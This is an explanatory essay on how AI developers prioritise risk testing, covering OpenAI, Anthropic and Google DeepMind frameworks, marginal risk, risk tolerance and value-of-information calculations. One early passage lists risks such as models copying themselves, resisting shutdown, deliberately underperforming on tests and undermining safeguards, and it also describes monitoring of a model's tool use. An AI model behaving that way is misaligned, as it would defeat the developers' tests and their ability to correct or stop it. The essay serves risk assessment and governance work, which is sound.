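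The condition also refers to tests of *capability*, so dangers that come from a model's tendencies or its setting are less likely to meet it. For example, a developer could give twenty copies of an agent the same weather forecast and count how many choose the same April weekend for maintenance. This test would be cheap and fairly good, but it would measure the agents' tendencies, since any of them could have chosen another date.

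OpenAI keeps a research list of risks it can't measure, including models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that deliberately underperform in tests, and models that undermine their own safeguards. The company promises to develop threat models and better tests for these risks, and to publish summaries where feasible. Some of them already affect decisions. For example, if a model reaches a high level in a tracked area and can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would still work. But there is no deadline for moving a risk from the research list to the tracked one.

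A danger can also stop being measurable. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that covered only measurable dangers would drop a danger just as models became too capable for the tests. It is safer to assume that a model has crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule it out. OpenAI has sometimes done this, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties.

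### The case for a short list

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is a good argument for selective testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

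The results had consequences because OpenAI had decided in advance which measures the threshold would trigger. It required its strictest security for work on Astra, and in mid-August a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard. It also began monitoring all of the model's tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A company is unlikely to accept these delays and this extra computing because of a brief entry in a long list of possible harms. It needs strong evidence about a specific danger, which takes time to gather.

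Expert time is scarce too. Only nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached for its cybercrime estimates took part. Even fewer people probably know both how to grow a pathogen and how to test a language model.

The strength of the argument depends on how much of the harm is concentrated in a few dangers. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 days of expert time and a list of 200 dangers. It can spend five days on each danger, which gives it a 10% chance of catching and fixing any given problem. Or it can spend 200 days on each of five dangers, which gives it an 80% chance of catching and fixing each of those problems and no chance of catching the others.

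- If the five dangers account for 90% of the expected harm, the deep tests prevent 0.8 × 90% = 72% of it. The broad search prevents 10%.
- If all 200 dangers are equally harmful, the five account for 2.5% of the harm. The deep tests prevent 0.8 × 2.5% = 2% of it, and the broad search still prevents 10%.

The two approaches are equal when the five chosen dangers account for one eighth of the harm, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%. A developer therefore doesn't need to choose perfectly. If a single epidemic could do more damage than thousands of local accidents combined, five well-chosen dangers could easily account for more than one eighth of the harm.

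A serious warning is also easier to miss in a list of 200 entries than in a list of five. The early warnings at OpenAI did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests before the Hugging Face breach, and a longer register might have made that problem worse.

### The case against it

All of this depends on the developer having picked the right five risks. Experts on biological weapons are likely to recommend testing for biological weapons risks, and the developer may not have consulted anyone who knows about power grids. Ziosi and colleagues point out that planning decisions determine which harms get attention and who has a say. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

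Assessors also tend to choose the risks that are easiest to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company evaluates only AI research under this threshold. It argues, reasonably, that faster AI research could speed up every other danger, and adds that AI research is "more tractable to assess" than other fields. A model's ability to speed up weapons research might be a greater worry and still go untested because nobody has a convenient way to measure it.

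Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI sensibly concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the breach came from tests it was not monitoring. The ranking may have been right on average, but OpenAI could only have learned where it was wrong by occasionally checking the work it had ranked lower. This is a reason to keep part of any budget for risks near the bottom of the list.

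Critics also object that companies rarely explain why they exclude risks, as the SaferAI grades described earlier showed. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer should start from the risks in the published literature and exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer should also document the reason for each exclusion. OpenAI, by contrast, lists a danger only if it meets the company's criteria.

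Taken literally, the rule would make the list very long. Scientists cannot agree that an obscure risk is negligible if none of them has studied it, so the least understood risks would be the hardest to remove. Campos and colleagues avoid most of this problem by separating assessment from testing. They want developers to consider all known risks but to concentrate detailed scenarios and tests on the most severe and probable ones. A developer could therefore deal with many risks in a sentence or two each. For example, it could write, "We did not test whether agents choose the same maintenance dates, because we assume that grid operators check them," and a grid operator that doesn't check them could correct the assumption.

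### Rules for setting priorities

The most common rule is to multiply severity by likelihood and start with the risks that score highest. This is simple and keeps assessors from devoting all their effort to the most frightening risks. But for a new danger, either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The product also doesn't indicate whether a test would help.

#### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk is* the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If criminals succeed in 1% of their attempts at a type of attack without a particular model and in 3% with it, the absolute risk is 3% and the marginal risk is two percentage points.

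A natural way to decide whether a safeguard is worth having is to check what similar models are already available. Refusing a criminal's request achieves little if the criminal can download a similar model for free. Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning and treats the added risk from a release as probably low if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards.

Much depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a successful attack this year is 1%, and each new model raises it by a tenth compared with the models already available. After 20 releases, the chance is:

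1% × 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7%

The risk has grown almost sevenfold, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. With a moving baseline, each developer measures its model against a level of risk that already includes the increases from earlier models.

Measuring against a fixed baseline shows how much the risk has grown. OpenAI compares the help its models give with known biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares against an imagined world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. These comparisons become more hypothetical as the baseline years recede. A developer could also refuse legitimate requests from biologists because of a risk that other companies' models created and that its refusals do not reduce.

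OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, find that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom but don't prevent one, because a second company could then relax its own safeguards to just above OpenAI's new level.

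According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally made a stronger commitment, which was to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That could well be true, but any developer can make the same argument about its competitors.

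Anthropic also has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, its board and an independent trust must approve it. Reporting both marginal and absolute risk is the best available compromise, since readers can see how much risk one company adds and how high the total is.

#### Risk tolerance

A *risk tolerance* is a limit on risk that an organisation promises not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would eventually like organisations to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a given period. Until that is practical, they suggest capping the probability of a described event, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure is only an illustration, and is far looser than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion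 flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Once developers have set a limit on risk and measured the danger a model poses, they can work out how good its safeguards need to be. Suppose at most one attack attempt in 1,000 may succeed, and one in ten would succeed without safeguards. The safeguards then have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise work. If a better model raises the success rate without safeguards to one in five, they have to stop 99.5%. Campos and colleagues call the measurable signs of danger *key risk indicators* and the measurable signs of protection *key control indicators*.

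The limit also helps assessors choose tests. If experts put the yearly chance of some harm between one in a million and one in 100,000, and the limit is one in 1,000, a test is unlikely to change the decision. The same is true if they put the chance between one in ten and one in two, because the developer should already be adding safeguards. Testing is more useful when the estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in ten, because the limit falls within that range.

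Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer explicitly sets such a tolerance. Each developer's choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

#### Expert panels

Assessors can also ask a group of experts to rank the dangers directly. This is quick and draws on knowledge that is hard to put into a formula, but the ranking depends heavily on which experts they ask.

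Suppose five experts rate the April weekend from 1 to 10. Four of them know little about electricity and give it a 2, and the fifth, who used to run a grid, gives it a 9. The average is 3.4, so the weekend ranks below a familiar danger that everyone rates 4. The organisers would do better to ask why one person disagreed so strongly. In a Delphi process, the fifth expert would at least have a chance to persuade the others.

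### Five dangers and two tests

The *value of information* is how much better off people can expect to be if they learn something before making a decision. For a test, it depends on what the developer would do with the result.

Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *L* the harm it would do without a safeguard, and *C* the cost of a safeguard that removes it completely. Without a test, the developer has to guess. It can accept an expected harm of *p* × *L* or pay *C* for the safeguard, and it should choose whichever is smaller. With a perfect test, it pays for the safeguard only when the danger is real, so the expected cost is *p* × *C*. As long as the safeguard costs less than the harm:

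value of the test = (the smaller of *p* × *L* and *C*) − *p* × *C*

Suppose a developer has two testing teams, and each can examine one risk before the next release. The figures below are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions.

| Danger | Chance it is real | Harm if real | Expected harm | Cost of safeguard | Weeks to build a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 12 | 50 |
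| Automated cyberattacks | 40% | 2,000 | 800 | 600 | 6 | 360 |
| Agents choose the same April weekend | 10% | 3,000 | 300 | 400 | 8 | 260 |
| Hidden instructions in emails | 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattery | 50% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Each rule selects a different pair:

- By expected harm, the developer tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- By ease of testing, it tests for flattery and hidden instructions.
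- By value of information, it tests for cyberattacks and the April weekend.

The cyber test is valuable because the safeguard, perhaps a release limited to trusted customers, is expensive and may be unnecessary. Without the test, the developer would pay $600 million for the safeguard to avoid an expected loss of $800 million. With the test, it would pay for the safeguard only 40% of the time, or $240 million on average, which saves $360 million.

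The biological test is worth much less, even though the danger is the worst on the list, because the safeguard is so small a burden compared with the harm that the developer should add it whatever the test finds. Something similar may now be true of parts of this field. Anthropic already has safeguards against helping novices make known biological weapons and has promised to maintain or improve them, so another test showing that its models could help novices might have little effect on its decisions, while a test of whether the safeguards work could affect them a good deal.

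The most valuable test can also be one for a famous danger. If the only way to prevent the biological attack were to cancel the model, at a cost of $4 billion, the developer would badly need to know whether the danger was real. The test would be worth $4 billion − 0.5 × $4 billion = $2 billion, far more than any other in the table.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test for the April weekend raises no false alarms but catches the problem only half the time. Its value falls by half, to $130 million, which is still more than the biological test is worth. The biological test would be the better choice only if the April test caught the problem less than about one time in five.

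The ranking is more sensitive to the estimate of harm. If the power shortage would do $300 million of damage instead of $3 billion, the $400 million safeguard would cost more than the disaster. Nobody would use it whatever the test result, so the test would be worth nothing. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of ten about an event that has never happened, so an assessor should check whether changing the most doubtful numbers changes the ranking.

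The calculation also covers only the five dangers in the table, so it can't show whether the developer should spend the money looking for a sixth.

### Who should choose?

Developers know their systems best, and only they can run some tests. But they don't bear all the harm. In the example, a developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage from a power shortage would also value the April test at zero. The rest would fall on the power companies' customers.

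A company's internal checks depend on its leaders. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the threat models and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team remained. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest policy, welcomed the new lower thresholds but found that the company still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

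Outside evaluators can challenge that judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. When METR published the review in May, it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

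A reviewer who receives a chapter on automated research will mostly comment on that topic. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information on the identified risks and whether its reasoning is sound, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. The policy doesn't specifically require them to look for missing risks, though adding this would take almost no effort. It also requires a full outside review only when a report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

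Regulators can make a company consider dangers that its own rules leave out, but this doesn't guarantee a good test for them. OpenAI (2026) explained that its governance framework applies its safety practices to specific legal requirements, including those of California and the EU. The framework covers manipulation, which the company's own policy had dropped. It also sets a far lower threshold for severity than that policy, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. However, it doesn't define capability levels for manipulation as it does for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

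Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. The argument is strong because technical expertise can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Virologists can estimate the chance of an epidemic, but their training gives them no special authority to decide what chance everyone else should accept. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to set explicit limits and consult the public about them.

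The public is less equipped to choose individual tests. Most people cannot tell whether a model's score on a virology test is alarming, and a vote would probably favour dangers that had recently been in the news. But people know a lot about their own work and what depends on it, so a dispatcher or a nurse in a care home could name dangers that would not occur to a developer. Developers could invite these suggestions and publish a short reply to each, saying whether they would test for the danger and why.
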